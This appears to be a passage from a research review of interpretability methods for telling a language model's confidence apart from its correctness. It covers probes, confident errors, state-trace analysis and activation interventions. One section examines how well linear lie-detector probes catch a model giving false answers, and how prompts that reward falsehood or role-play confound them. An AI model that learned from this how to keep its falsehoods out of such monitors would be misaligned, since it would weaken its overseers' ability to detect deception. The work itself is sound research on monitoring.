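*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) applied a similar two-by-two analysis to individual features. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features responded only to uncertainty, some only to incorrectness, and some to both. Suppressing the pure uncertainty features lowered accuracy, while suppressing the pure incorrectness features made no meaningful difference. The model may therefore represent incorrectness separately without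 using that information. However, the pure incorrectness features distinguished their cases much less sharply than the pure uncertainty features did, and other parts of the model could hold the same information.

### Lie detectors when the false answer is more likely

Models usually give true answers a higher probability, so a lie detector trained on ordinary answers could learn to detect likelihood instead of truthfulness. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with prompts that rewarded false answers, which made the false answer more likely than the true one. On Llama 3.3 70B, the paper tested nine linear probes based on earlier work.

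Three probes still separated true from false answers almost perfectly, with AUCs of at least 0.98. Five scored between 0.588 and 0.791, and one fell below chance, at 0.399. Likelihood therefore seems to confound some of these probes but not all.

More probes failed another test, in which the true answer broke an instruction and the false answer obeyed it. Eight of the nine probes scored below chance, between 0.032 and 0.393. The ninth scored 0.956, but 0.000 on a third test, in which the model played a character who privately held a false belief. A researcher who had run only the test that reversed likelihood would have passed several probes that depended heavily on compliance with instructions.

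The team then trained a new probe on simple facts and on questions whose instructions demanded the false answer. It scored 1.000 on all three tests, which is unsurprising because its training data already separated truth from likelihood and compliance. Its score of 0.976 on a fourth test is stronger evidence. In that test, the model played characters who reject established facts, and the researchers placed true and false answers after the same character description.

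Passing several such tests does not establish what a probe detects. In Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe that reads the model's response to a question about whether it lied was nearly perfect on the first three tests but scored 0.171 on the character test. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounds probably remain.

### Disagreements between probes and outputs

Conflict cases also occur without special prompts. By 2023, several researchers had found that probes judged the truth of statements more accurately than the models' own outputs, and some interpreted the gap as lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined disagreements between probes and outputs in GPT2-XL and GPT-J on three sets of two-answer questions. The probes were more accurate in all six comparisons. For GPT-J, their lead ranged from 0.7 percentage points on general yes–no questions to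 20.6 points on CREAK, a set of factual claims.

If a model represented the truth internally but produced a different answer, the probe should assign high probability to the correct answer while the output assigns high probability to a wrong one. Liu and colleagues found that such cases were rare except on the CREAK dataset. Most disagreements occurred when the probe or the output was uncertain, and the probes' probabilities matched their accuracy better than the outputs' did. They therefore attributed much of the probes' advantage to better calibration on uncertain answers.

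The exception on CREAK is hard to interpret because the outputs there were close to chance, and a better prompt might have changed the result. The probes had also been trained on many labelled examples, while the models had been given none. After the team fine-tuned GPT2-XL on true question–answer pairs, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 points on two of the three datasets.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

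High-confidence errors are a natural source of cases in which confidence and correctness disagree. But a model may be confidently wrong simply because it learned a false fact. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, excluded this possibility by looking for errors that met three conditions:

1. The model gave the right answer in all six attempts at the plain question.
2. It gave a wrong answer when the question had a different introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project.
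3. Its certainty in the wrong answer was above a threshold.

They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by the gap between the top two token probabilities, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they took equal numbers of right and wrong answers and chose the threshold that minimised the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it. Depending on the model, dataset and measure, 10% to 40% of errors on known questions were above the threshold.

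*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) extended the work with more natural prompts. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses. Across the prompts tested, models made errors on about 4% to 14% of the questions they had consistently answered correctly. With the natural prompts, 9% to 43% of the errors had high certainty. For Mistral-7B, this works out to confident errors on just under 1% of known questions in one dataset and 2% to 4% in the other.

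The first of these studies argues that such errors are a distinct kind. A simpler view is that they are the upper tail of one distribution of certainty. The main evidence for a distinct kind is that the same questions tend to produce confident errors under different prompts. In the later study, Simhi and colleagues measured this overlap by dividing the number of errors shared by two groups of prompts by the number that occurred under either. On one dataset, average overlap was 13% to 41% for confident errors, compared with 4% to 14% for equally sized random sets of errors.

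The overlap between prompts makes it unlikely that confident errors are random noise, but a single distribution also predicts overlap if certainty is fairly stable across prompts. Suppose two prompts each produce 1,000 errors, of which 600 are the same, and a researcher selects the 200 most certain from each. If certainty varied randomly between prompts, about 24 selected errors would be shared, an overlap of 6%. If it did not vary at all, about 120 would be shared, an overlap of 43%. Most observed values fall between these figures. Selecting the longest questions would also give a high overlap, without showing that errors on long questions are a distinct kind.

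The certainty distributions in both papers also rise smoothly, with no obvious break at the threshold. A better test would compare the overlap among the most certain errors with the overlap among the least certain. If they were equally high, stable certainty would be enough to explain the result.

Knowledge can also vary in strength. Simhi and colleagues found that steering corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions the model never answered correctly. They take this to support their distinction between errors with and without knowledge. But the gap may also arise because steering works better when the right answer is already a close second. Their test for knowledge used the model's most likely answer and five samples at a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely answers. If a model gave the right answer a probability of 70% and a single rival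 30%, all six answers would still be correct 43% of the time.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) classifies confident errors by whether they persist when the question is reworded, which avoids having to determine whether the model knew the answer. This classification describes how the errors behave and does not require them to have a separate mechanism. Researchers can likewise use confident errors as cases in which confidence and the target disagree, without settling whether they are a distinct kind of error.

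### Rare cases and artificial cases

It takes many questions to collect a few conflict cases. In the self-judgement study, 5,549 mathematics questions yielded only 104 correct answers that OLMo-3-7B rejected and 221 wrong answers that it endorsed. One later test on MMLU had just four correct but rejected answers, and the self-judgement direction's AUC of 0.841 had a 95% interval from 0.504 to 0.984. The selected questions were also unusual, because the model had to answer each one sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly, and judge its answer confidently each time. The results may not apply to questions that a model always gets right.

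Artificial cases are easier to produce in large numbers, but they can introduce other differences. A prompt that makes a false answer likely may also activate features related to role-play, instructions or rewards. Inserted errors have a similar problem. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that a probe detected errors inserted into a model's reasoning with an AUC above 0.98, but did not predict whether those errors would reach the final answer. The probe may have detected an abrupt change in the text as well as the error.

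Researchers can reduce this risk by creating conflict cases in several ways, then training the probe on cases made in some of those ways and testing it on the rest. Jayabahu did this on a small scale with four question templates for the inferred bit. In the later layers, a probe trained on two templates reached AUCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on the other two. All four templates required the same kind of comparison, so a harder test would use naturally occurring cases or a different task.

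## Testing whether one dimension explains the data

Matching, statistical adjustment and conflict cases all require a measure of confidence, and any remaining signal may reflect only the part of confidence that the measure missed. State-trace analysis needs no measure of the hidden variable. A researcher plots two outcomes against each other across many conditions and checks whether changes in any single variable could have produced the whole pattern. The psychologist Donald Bamber introduced the method in 1979. Newell and Dunn (2008), in *Dimensions in data*, urged psychologists to use it more widely because the usual inference from dissociations to multiple processes is flawed.

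### One variable, one rising curve

Suppose that two outcomes, x and y, depend on a hidden variable θ, so that x = g₁(θ) and y = g₂(θ), and that both outcomes always rise with θ. Each value of x then corresponds to exactly one value of θ, which in turn fixes y:

y = g₂(g₁⁻¹(x)).

This combined function also rises, so every condition must fall on one rising curve. In the earlier example with two thresholds, the curve is y = Φ(Φ⁻¹(x) − 1), but the argument holds even if the researcher does not know the curve's shape or cannot write a formula for it.

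If one variable raises both outcomes, a condition with a higher x than another cannot have a lower y. A single pair of conditions that breaks this rule, called a *crossed pair*, rules out every model of this kind, unless noise produced it. Converting percentages to log-odds or z-scores can create or remove an interaction, but it cannot change the result of this test, which depends only on the order of the values.

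In *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, Dunn and Kirsner (1988) proposed a related pattern, *reversed association*, as better evidence than a dissociation. They define it as any relation between two tasks that neither consistently rises nor consistently falls. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, break it into two findings: the two outcomes change in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair.

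A double dissociation is weaker evidence than a reversed association because each half depends on finding no effect, and a floor or ceiling can hide an effect. A reversed association depends only on observed differences. It also rules out a variable that raises one outcome and lowers the other, because such a variable could explain a crossed pair but not the pairs that move together. A researcher who already knows that the variable raises both outcomes needs only the crossed pair.

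Kadlec and van Rooij show that even a reversed association does not establish two independent processes. Suppose that one process, p₁, completely determines another, p₂ = −p₁². An outcome equal to their sum, p₁ − p₁², rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls, while an outcome that follows p₁ alone keeps rising. Something similar could happen in a steering experiment if strengthening the vector first made a concept easier to name and then disrupted the model's output.

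### An example with six conditions

Suppose a researcher gives a model factual questions and measures how often its answer is correct and how often it keeps that answer after the user objects. The questions have obscure or plain wording, and the prompt contains no worked examples, two or eight. Each condition uses 1,000 different questions. These are the invented results:

| Wording | Worked examples | Correct | Answer kept |
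|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 0 | 30% | 10% |
| Obscure | 2 | 45% | 20% |
| Obscure | 8 | 60% | 35% |
| Plain | 0 | 55% | 30% |
| Plain | 2 | 70% | 40% |
| Plain | 8 | 85% | 75% |

Plain wording adds 25 percentage points to accuracy regardless of the number of examples in the prompt. It adds 20 points to the share of answers the model keeps when there are zero or two examples, but 40 points when there are eight. An analysis of variance, which tests whether averages differ across conditions, would find no interaction between wording and examples for accuracy but a clear one for answers kept, where the extra 20 points are about 7.5 standard errors. The researcher might conclude that keeping an answer involves a separate mechanism in which wording and examples combine.

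However, when the conditions are sorted by accuracy, the accuracies are 30, 45, 55, 60, 70 and 85, and the shares of answers kept are 10, 20, 30, 35, 40 and 75. Both rise at every step, so one variable, such as confidence, could have produced all six points. The large final jump, from 40 to 75, only means that the curve relating share kept to accuracy is steep there.

If the model had kept 55% of its answers, not 35%, with obscure wording and eight examples, plain wording would add 20 points to the share of answers kept at every number of examples, and the interaction would disappear. But going from that condition to plain wording with two examples would raise accuracy from 60% to 70% while lowering the share of answers kept from 55% to 40%. No rising curve passes through both points, and because the outcomes rise together in other pairs of conditions, this is a reversed association. The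 analysis of variance would therefore find no interaction in data that one variable could not explain, although it found one in the earlier data, which one variable could explain.

### Applying the test to a language model

The researcher first chooses the two outcomes that the separate-mechanism claim attributes to different computations. Each should change in only one direction across the experiment's range. Accuracy on a yes–no task is a poor choice, because a growing bias towards "yes" can raise accuracy and then lower it. The shares of "yes" answers on trials with and without a signal, measured separately, are safer choices. In a steering experiment, the steering strength should stay below the level at which the vector disrupts the model's output.

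The design needs at least two manipulations, as *Interactions of working and long-term memory* explains. The first should vary strength over many levels to trace the curve. The second should affect one outcome more than the other if the claim is right. For example, to test whether detection and naming are separate, a researcher could vary the injection strength and repeat every level with part of the supposed naming circuit ablated.

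The two sets of conditions must also overlap in their outcomes. If every plain-wording condition in the six-condition example had scored higher than every obscure-wording one on both outcomes, no crossed pair could have appeared between the two sets, whatever mechanisms the model contained. A small pilot run can show which strengths will make the sets overlap.

The test has no fixed minimum number of conditions, but more levels make it stricter. If each set has three levels and outcomes rise at every level, the two sets can interleave in 20 possible orders on each axis. With five levels, there are 252 possible orders. If a single variable explains the data, the order must be the same on both axes, which is less likely to happen by chance when more orders are possible.

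To allow for noise, the researcher fits the best rising curve to the points and measures how far the data depart from it. In the changed example, the smallest adjustment is to treat the accuracies of 60% and 70% as equal, at about 65%, because a very steep curve could then pass through both points. The 10-point difference is 4.7 standard errors with 1,000 questions per condition but only 1.5 with 100, which is too small for the researcher to reject a single curve.

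To test the fit formally, the researcher simulates many datasets from the fitted curve, refits a curve to each, and counts how often the misfit is at least as large as in the real data. If the same questions appear in every condition, the simulation has to preserve the correlation between their results. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* also lists Bayesian alternatives, which can measure support for a single curve, whereas a non-significant misfit may only mean the sample was small.

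### What the method found for remember/know judgements

The dispute over recollection and familiarity is a test case. *In Defense of the Signal Detection Interpretation of Remember/Know Judgments* (2004) defends the two-threshold account of "remember" and "know" responses. If an experiment changes memory strength but neither threshold, the rate of "remember" responses and the overall rate of recognition should lie on one curve. If the thresholds also move, the points can scatter even with only one kind of memory signal.

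A reanalysis of data from 37 studies used conditions in which the thresholds should have been constant, and found little or no evidence of a second dimension. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* (Huang and Shanks, 2021) describes the relation between "remember" responses and the rate of correct recognition as rising consistently but not in a straight line, as signal detection theory predicts.

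Data can show a dissociation and still fall on a single curve, as they did in an experiment with 227 students. People sometimes falsely recognise words that resemble the ones they studied. In earlier studies, words with a related meaning drew more false "remember" responses and words with a similar sound drew more false "know" responses. Researchers had taken this difference as a sign of distinct memory processes. The experiment reproduced the difference, but false "remember" responses still rose consistently with overall false recognition across both kinds of word.

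Critics have obtained different results with the same method. Ingram, Mickes and Wixted (2012), in *Recollection Can Be Weak and Familiarity Can Be Strong*, accept that a one-dimensional model can fit almost all remember/know results, but their own state-trace analysis favoured two processes. They concluded that both processes vary in strength, so a confident "know" response reflects strong familiarity, not weak recollection. Huang and Shanks also cite experiments in which trying to retrieve a memory had opposite effects on recollection and on priming, which is easier processing of something a person has met before. These results are a serious problem for a single-variable account, but other researchers have not replicated them consistently.

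The choice of outcomes may also hide a second process. In a model by Wixted and Mickes, which Huang and Shanks describe, recollection and familiarity are separate signals, but confidence that an item is old depends only on their sum. If a researcher plots two outcomes that depend only on this sum, the points will lie on one curve even if the model is correct. To detect the second process, the researcher would need an outcome, such as memory for the source, that depends more on one of the signals. The 37 studies therefore show that one variable can explain these judgements, but they don't rule out a second.

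### When averaging produces a second dimension

A crossed pair can also come from averaging. Suppose that for every question, the proportion of answers a model keeps is the square of the proportion that are correct, so every question lies on the same rising curve. In one condition, accuracy is 50% on every question, and the model keeps 25% of its answers. In another, accuracy is 10% on half the questions and 80% on the rest, which averages 45%. The model keeps 1% of its answers on the first half and 64% on the second, which averages 32.5%. The second condition has lower average accuracy but more answers kept, even though one variable determines both outcomes for every question.

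Newell, Dunn and Kalish (2010), in *The dimensionality of perceptual category learning*, reanalysed an experiment and found that its apparent second dimension depended on which participants were included in the average. Participants had learned to sort stimuli into categories, in some conditions while also performing a memory task. The plot seemed to show two dimensions, as a theory with two learning systems predicts. Three modified replications showed only one, and so did a further analysis of the original data that excluded participants who had failed to learn the categories. This further analysis is weaker evidence than the replications, because excluding people based on their performance can itself distort the comparison.

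Researchers who study language models can plot easy and difficult questions separately and check whether the same crossed pairs appear in each plot. They can also use a hierarchical model, which estimates how people or questions vary within each condition. Pratte and Rouder (2012) combined such a model with state-trace logic to study recollection and familiarity.

### Why dimensions do not count mechanisms

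Ashby (2014), in *Is State-Trace Analysis an Appropriate Tool for Assessing the Number of Cognitive Systems?*, objected that psychologists were using the method to answer a question it was not designed for. Part of the objection is that the method requires every outcome to rise steadily with the hidden variable. Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, illustrate this with a model of category learning in which one parameter, w, is the share of attention given to the first of two features. Accuracy rises with w if only the first feature matters, but if both matter equally, it peaks at w = 0.5 and then falls. Plotting these two accuracies against each other as w varies gives a curve that rises and then bends back, and a researcher who tests only for a rising curve will wrongly infer a second variable. One reply is that the researcher should choose a different outcome, because one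 that falls as the hidden variable grows is a poor measure of it. That helps only if the researcher has an independent reason to expect a steady rise.

A more basic objection is that the number of varying quantities does not determine the number of systems. Ashby and Bamber imagine a cannon fired with different barrel angles, amounts of powder and weights of ball. The ball's horizontal and vertical speed as it leaves the barrel determine its maximum height, flight time and distance, so the data are two-dimensional. Observers could still disagree about the number of processes. One could count a single process because Newton's laws explain the whole flight. Another could count two, one that sets the speed and one that sets the direction. A third could also count two, but define them as vertical and horizontal motion.

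Ashby and Bamber also prove a general version of this point. They define a single system as one in which changing any parameter affects both tasks or neither. Under that definition, any plot without horizontal or vertical stretches can come from either a single-system or a multiple-systems model. A perfectly flat stretch would favour multiple systems, but a researcher would need a very large sample to distinguish it from a slight slope. *State-trace analysis* (2020), a reply to Ashby's later criticisms, agrees that the method does not by itself decide between theories about systems, but defends it as one useful tool for testing them.

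Two mechanisms can produce a single curve if the manipulations change both of them together. Suppose a detector always puts its threshold halfway between the average strength on trials with and without a signal. Its hit rate is then Φ(d′/2) and its false-alarm rate is Φ(−d′/2). When the signal becomes clearer, both the quality of the evidence and the threshold change, yet all the points lie on one curve, along which false alarms decrease as hits increase. A manipulation that changed only the threshold, such as an instruction to be cautious, would move points off the curve. A researcher who finds one dimension should therefore try different kinds of manipulation before concluding that a second variable is unnecessary.

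Two dimensions are also compatible with one mechanism plus a response bias. In the changed six-condition example, eight worked examples might have made the model more reluctant to revise any answer, whatever its confidence. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* has a similar problem. It compared questions about what people in a scene thought, did and felt, and rejected a single curve for all three pairs of question types (p < .001). But the outcome was the share of "yes" answers, and the largest departures tended to occur on items whose correct answer was "no", so differences in willingness to say "yes" could have contributed. Researchers can look for such a bias by comparing false-alarm rates across conditions. They can also add a third outcome, which Ashby and Bamber show makes it possible to distinguish two varying quantities from three or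 more.

### Neural networks and language models

Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014), in *State-Trace Analysis*, tested the method on small neural networks whose design they knew. They trained a *simple recurrent network*, which receives its own previous internal state as part of each input, to predict sequences of two symbols. The third symbol in each group of three matched the first in one task and differed from it in the other. They plotted learning on one task against learning on the other at seven stages of training. Networks with learning rates of 0.15 and 0.40 produced separate curves. When Yeates and colleagues predicted learning on one task from learning on the other, adding the learning rate as a predictor raised the adjusted R² from 94.6% to 98.1%.

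The separate curves indicated a second varying quantity, because the learning rate changed the balance between the two tasks as well as the speed of learning. They did not indicate a second system, since the networks had the same architecture at both learning rates. A simpler network with one layer and no recurrent loop produced a single curve. The regression assumed straight lines, so it is a weaker test than fitting the best rising curve, but the two curves were also visibly separate on the plot.

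That experiment used the networks' performance, not their activations. State-trace analysis has no well-known application to a language model's activations, though a less visible one may exist. Neuroscientists have used internal signals as the two outcomes. *An examination of the ERP correlates of recognition memory using state-trace analysis* (Freeman, Dennis and Dunn, 2010) applied the method to electrical recordings of brain activity. *Using state-trace analysis to dissociate the functions of the human hippocampus* (2013) used it to compare the hippocampus and perirhinal cortex without assuming a particular relation between a region's function and the measured activity. Probe scores and patching effects have an equally uncertain relation to a model's computations, so they could serve as outcomes in the same way. For instance, each layer in the published profiles of detection and identification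 could supply one point.

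## Intervening on activations: is stated confidence computed separately from token probability?

State-trace analysis can suggest that two outcomes depend on more than one varying quantity, but it cannot locate the parts of a model that produce them. Researchers have to change the model's activations to find those parts. Kumaran and colleagues changed activations in Gemma 3 27B to compare two accounts of stated confidence that they took from research on decision-making in the brain.

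On the *first-order account*, stated confidence is a readout of the signal that chose the answer, which in a language model is the token probabilities. On the *second-order account*, a further computation evaluates the answer, using information correlated with the first signal but partly independent of it. The two accounts differ on whether a system can detect its own errors. If a system chooses between two options and takes its confidence from the same signal, it can never rate its choice below 50%, because it would then have chosen the other option. A system with a second source of information can rate its choice as probably wrong. The contrast is less sharp for open-ended questions, where a model's most likely answer may have a probability of only 20%.

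Kumaran and colleagues also asked whether the model computes confidence only when prompted for a rating (*just-in-time* computation) or evaluates every answer automatically and stores the result (*cached retrieval*). The timing does not settle whether confidence is computed separately from token probability, since a model could store a plain summary of its token probabilities or make a fresh evaluation on request. Most of the experiments concern when and where the model computes confidence, and only two bear directly on what it computes.

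### The line break after the answer

Gemma first answered trivia questions, 77.4% of them correctly. In a second run, the prompt repeated each question with Gemma's answer and then asked for one of ten confidence classes. The researchers focused on activations at the line break just after the answer and at the colon that ends the prompt, where Gemma produces its rating. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the activations at the line break cannot reflect the request that follows it. But the prompt opened by mentioning an earlier answer by Gemma, which may have hinted that an evaluation was coming.

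Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers. The token after the line break served as a control.

| Intervention | Line break | Final colon | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Strongest at layers 21–25 | Strongest at layers 30–35 | No effect |
| Patching | 24.3% of lost confidence recovered at layer 25 | Almost full recovery in late layers | −1.4% |
| Mean ablation | Partial disruption, strongest at layer 25 | Partial disruption after layer 30 | No effect |
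| Swapping | Strongest at layer 26 | Effect at later layers | No effect |

To make a steering vector, the researchers subtracted the average activation of 25 "No chance" answers from that of 25 "Almost certain" answers. All 50 answers were correct, so correctness could not explain the difference. They scaled the vector to 3% of the residual stream's norm and added two or five times the result to the activations. Steering worked at the line break, which is evidence against a purely just-in-time account, under which there would be no confidence signal there to steer. But answers with high stated confidence also tended to have higher token probabilities, so the vector may have contained token confidence. Steering is therefore not evidence for or against the model computing stated confidence separately from token probability.

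Patching at the line break could have restored the content of the answer, from which the model might compute confidence anew at later positions. The near-complete recovery at the final colon was expected, because the model converts the last activation there directly into its output.

Mean ablation also shows that Gemma normally depends on the line break to some extent. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, the same ablation had no effect, although patching at the line break still did. Probes found information about confidence throughout the reasoning text, especially near its end, so the model could probably use copies from elsewhere.

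To separate the effects of confidence and content, the swap experiment inserted the line-break activation from one trial, the donor, into another, the recipient. Every donor carries traces of a different question and answer, so if only content mattered, high- and low-confidence donors should disrupt the recipient's rating to a similar degree. Instead, low-confidence donors lowered the ratings of 400 high-confidence recipients, and high-confidence donors raised the ratings of 400 low-confidence ones. Both shifts were larger than those from donors whose confidence matched the recipient's.

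This is the best evidence that the line break carries confidence, but it does not show whether the signal is first-order or second-order. The experiment matched donors and recipients only on question and answer length. High-confidence donors probably also had higher token probabilities and more familiar subjects, and a first-order signal would transfer between trials just as well as a second-order one. A more decisive experiment would compare donors that have equal token probabilities but different stated confidence, and donors that have equal stated confidence but different token probabilities.

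### The route to the final colon

To trace how confidence reaches the output, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions, 12 layers at a time, and counted how often the rating changed. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Blocked attention | Ratings changed | Layers of strongest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon to question and answer | About 10% | None beyond control |
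| Final colon to control token | About 10% | – |
| Final colon to line break | About 21% | 30–36 |
| Line break to answer | About 20% | 22–28 |

The order of the layers suggests that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the final colon. Blocking the final colon from attending to the line break had a modest effect, leaving almost four in five ratings unchanged.

With the original, longer prompt, blocking that route had no more effect than the control. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information travelled indirectly, through the hundred or more tokens in between. That possibility weakens their case against just-in-time computation in the longer prompt, because those tokens could also have gathered information from the question and answer after the request appeared. The shorter prompt has fewer such indirect routes, so its null result is more persuasive.

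In a further test with the longer prompt, 70% of ratings changed when no later token could attend to the answer, and 40% still changed when only the line break could. The line break therefore passes on much, but not all, of the information about the answer that the model uses in its ratings.

### A second computation or a better measure?

One argument for the second-order account comes from interventions at the colon just before the answer, where the last-layer activation determines the first answer token. Kumaran and colleagues reason that if stated confidence were read from the signals that generate the answer, changing this activation should change the rating. Steering, patching and ablation at the colon did not change it. Activations there also predicted stated confidence much less well than those at the line break (R² of about 0.2 versus about 0.75).

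However, the model cannot summarize how likely the whole answer was until the answer is complete. As it processes each answer token, it can compare that token with its prediction from the earlier text, and it could store the result at the line break. A first-order account of this kind is also consistent with finding no effect at the earlier colon.

The other argument is based on how much of the variance in stated confidence different predictors explain. The researchers predicted stated confidence from six summaries of the answer's token log-probabilities: the mean, minimum, maximum, variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Individually, these explained between 2.5% and 10.1% of the variance, and together they explained 10.0%. Adding the line-break activations at layer 40 raised R² by 0.38. Log-probability, at least as these summaries measure it, therefore explains stated confidence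 poorly.

A single signal could still produce these figures. Suppose Gemma has one confidence signal, which the activations encode perfectly. The signal shares 48% of its variance with stated confidence and 21% with the log-probability summaries, and stated confidence and the summaries are related only through it. The summaries will then explain 0.48 × 0.21 = 0.10 of the variance in stated confidence, and adding the activations will raise this to 0.48, a gain of 0.38. The activations add so much here only because they are a better measure of the same confidence.

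The example is inconsistent with another of the study's results. If this signal were also the only link between each measure and correctness, the mean log-probability should separate right from wrong answers less well than stated confidence does. Assuming normal distributions, its AUC would be about 0.63, but it was actually 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence. The two measures therefore seem to carry partly different information about correctness, which is the weakest of the three readings of a separate-mechanism claim.

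It is also unclear whether the additional 0.38 reflects an evaluation of the answer. The analysis predicts stated confidence, and a model might tend to rate certain topics or types of answer higher whether or not the answers are correct. To rule this out, researchers could test whether the part of stated confidence that log-probabilities do not explain helps predict correctness. They could also add baselines that the six summaries leave out, such as semantic entropy and the probability the model assigns to "true".

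The log-probabilities came from the first run, while the activations and ratings came from the second, and log-probabilities can change with the prompt. This mismatch probably isn't the main reason for the low correlation, because log-probabilities explained even less of the variance in ratings from the first run (4.9%). More seriously, the gain peaked at layer 40, well after the layers where interventions at the line break worked best, so some of what the regression found at that layer may not influence the rating.

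### Perpendicular directions can carry the same signal

Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for separate mechanisms in the geometry of activations. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, they trained one linear probe to predict how often a model would solve a problem and another to predict the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes reached R² values on test questions of 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence. The cosine between their weight vectors stayed below 0.04 at every layer, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means pointing in the same direction. They infer that the model probably keeps separate subspaces for accuracy and stated confidence.

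Probes with perpendicular directions can still have correlated outputs. In a model with only two activations, x and y, an accuracy probe that reads x has the direction (1, 0), and a confidence probe that reads y has the direction (0, 1). If an earlier layer computes one confidence signal, c, and writes it to both x and y, every activation vector has the form (c, c). Both probes then output c on every question, so their outputs have a correlation of 1, and both outputs come from the same computation.

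Two probes can also have uncorrelated outputs when their directions are not orthogonal. Let y = −x + e, where e is independent of x. A probe with direction (1, 1) computes x + y = e, which is uncorrelated with x, the output of a probe with direction (1, 0), although the angle between the two directions is only 45 degrees.

In a large model, a cosine near 0 is also expected by default. The residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions, and about 95% of randomly chosen pairs of directions in it have a cosine between −0.033 and 0.033. Noise in the trained weights also pushes the cosine toward 0. A useful baseline would be the cosine between two accuracy probes trained on different halves of the data. If that is also low, a low cosine between accuracy and confidence is little evidence that the model represents them separately.

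Miao and Ungar acknowledge that two perpendicular probes could belong to correlated subspaces, so they extracted ten directions for each property and measured the angles between the two sets. The average angle ranged from 76.0° to 79.6° across layers, compared with 79.1° for random subspaces. This makes it less likely that the probes missed a shared direction, but it does not remove the problem in the two-dimensional example, where the subspaces are perpendicular and the signals are identical.

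The angle also depended on the prompt. The accuracy probe used activations from a prompt that asked only for a solution, and the confidence probe used activations from one that asked only for a rating. When Miao and Ungar instead computed directions from differences between average activations, the cosine reached +0.26 with the rating-only prompt and fell as low as −0.63 with a prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution. A relationship that changes this much is hard to attribute to two fixed mechanisms.

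Steering gives more direct evidence. Moving along the confidence direction changed Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 23% to 99%. When a model rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same response, stronger steering also reduced its accuracy, so the near-perpendicular directions did not have independent effects.

### Steering a belief about solvability

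In *Confidence is Not Competence*, Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) made the stronger claim that models assess a problem with one system and solve it with another. They trained a probe to predict whether the model would solve a problem from the activation at the problem's last token. The training data were 423 solved and 423 unsolved problems, balanced for topic and length, and the probe's accuracy was 70% to 75%. They called its output the model's "solvability belief".

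They then added the probe's direction to the activations on problems the model was expected to fail. On hard math problems, the probe's estimate of success rose from 0.04 to 0.97, but the model still solved 8.4% of them. The pattern was the same on three other kinds of task.

Adding a probe's own weight vector to its input always raises its output, even if that direction has no effect on the rest of the model, so the rise to 0.97 does not establish that the model's assessment changed. Sanyal and colleagues would need a separate check, such as whether the steered model also states higher confidence. Even if it did, there is little reason to expect more confidence to enable a model to solve problems beyond its ability.

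Their other evidence is the number of dimensions in which activations vary, which they measured with the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and k if it is spread equally over k directions. It was 33.6 for problems the probe rated solvable and 44.4 for those it rated unsolvable, compared with 16.0 during successful reasoning and 17.9 during failed reasoning. But the first two figures describe activations at the ends of prompts and the other two describe activations within solutions, and activations in a single system could vary along more dimensions for one kind of text than for another. A difference in dimensionality also does not show that two signals are independent.

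### Confidence measures that move apart in dialogue

*Not One Belief* compared four confidence measures over the same conversations. After Qwen2.5-7B had answered 200 trivia questions, a user replied in one of several ways. These are the average changes from the first answer to the second:

| User's reply | Stated confidence | Answer likelihood | Correctness probe | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
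| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Objects and offers a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and offers the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

The study concludes that these measures cannot all be estimates of one underlying confidence. The reversals rule out a single variable with a fixed relation to every measure. But each measure may reflect a shared confidence along with influences of its own, as when a shift in one threshold produced a reversal in the earlier signal detection example. For instance, an answer becomes more likely when it already appears in the conversation, because the model can repeat it. The general fall in stated confidence occurred in Qwen2.5-7B but not in the other model families.

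The study involved no interventions, and its probe results held up on new questions only in Qwen2.5-7B and, with some corrections to the data, in Llama-3-8B. It does show that researchers should measure confidence again at each turn. Before the user objected and offered a wrong answer, likelihood separated right from wrong answers far better than stated confidence did (AUC 0.852 versus 0.564). Afterwards, likelihood did worse than stated confidence (0.630 versus 0.729).

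### Shared components for accuracy and uncertainty

If uncertainty had its own mechanism, some interventions should change it without changing accuracy. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for such interventions in eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They asked each question 32 times and trained a probe on last-layer activations to predict the share of correct answers. They then checked whether the probe's output and the model's accuracy responded to the same interventions.

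The first test replaced the input vectors of the question's subject with zeros, then restored the original activations at one location at a time. If the same components determined both the probability of the correct answer and the probe's confidence, restoring half of the lost probability should also restore half of the lost confidence. This rule predicted the recovery well, with an R² above 0.6 in most cases. The second test removed one attention or MLP layer at a time. The change in the probe's output predicted the change in accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, although the median R² was only 0.33.

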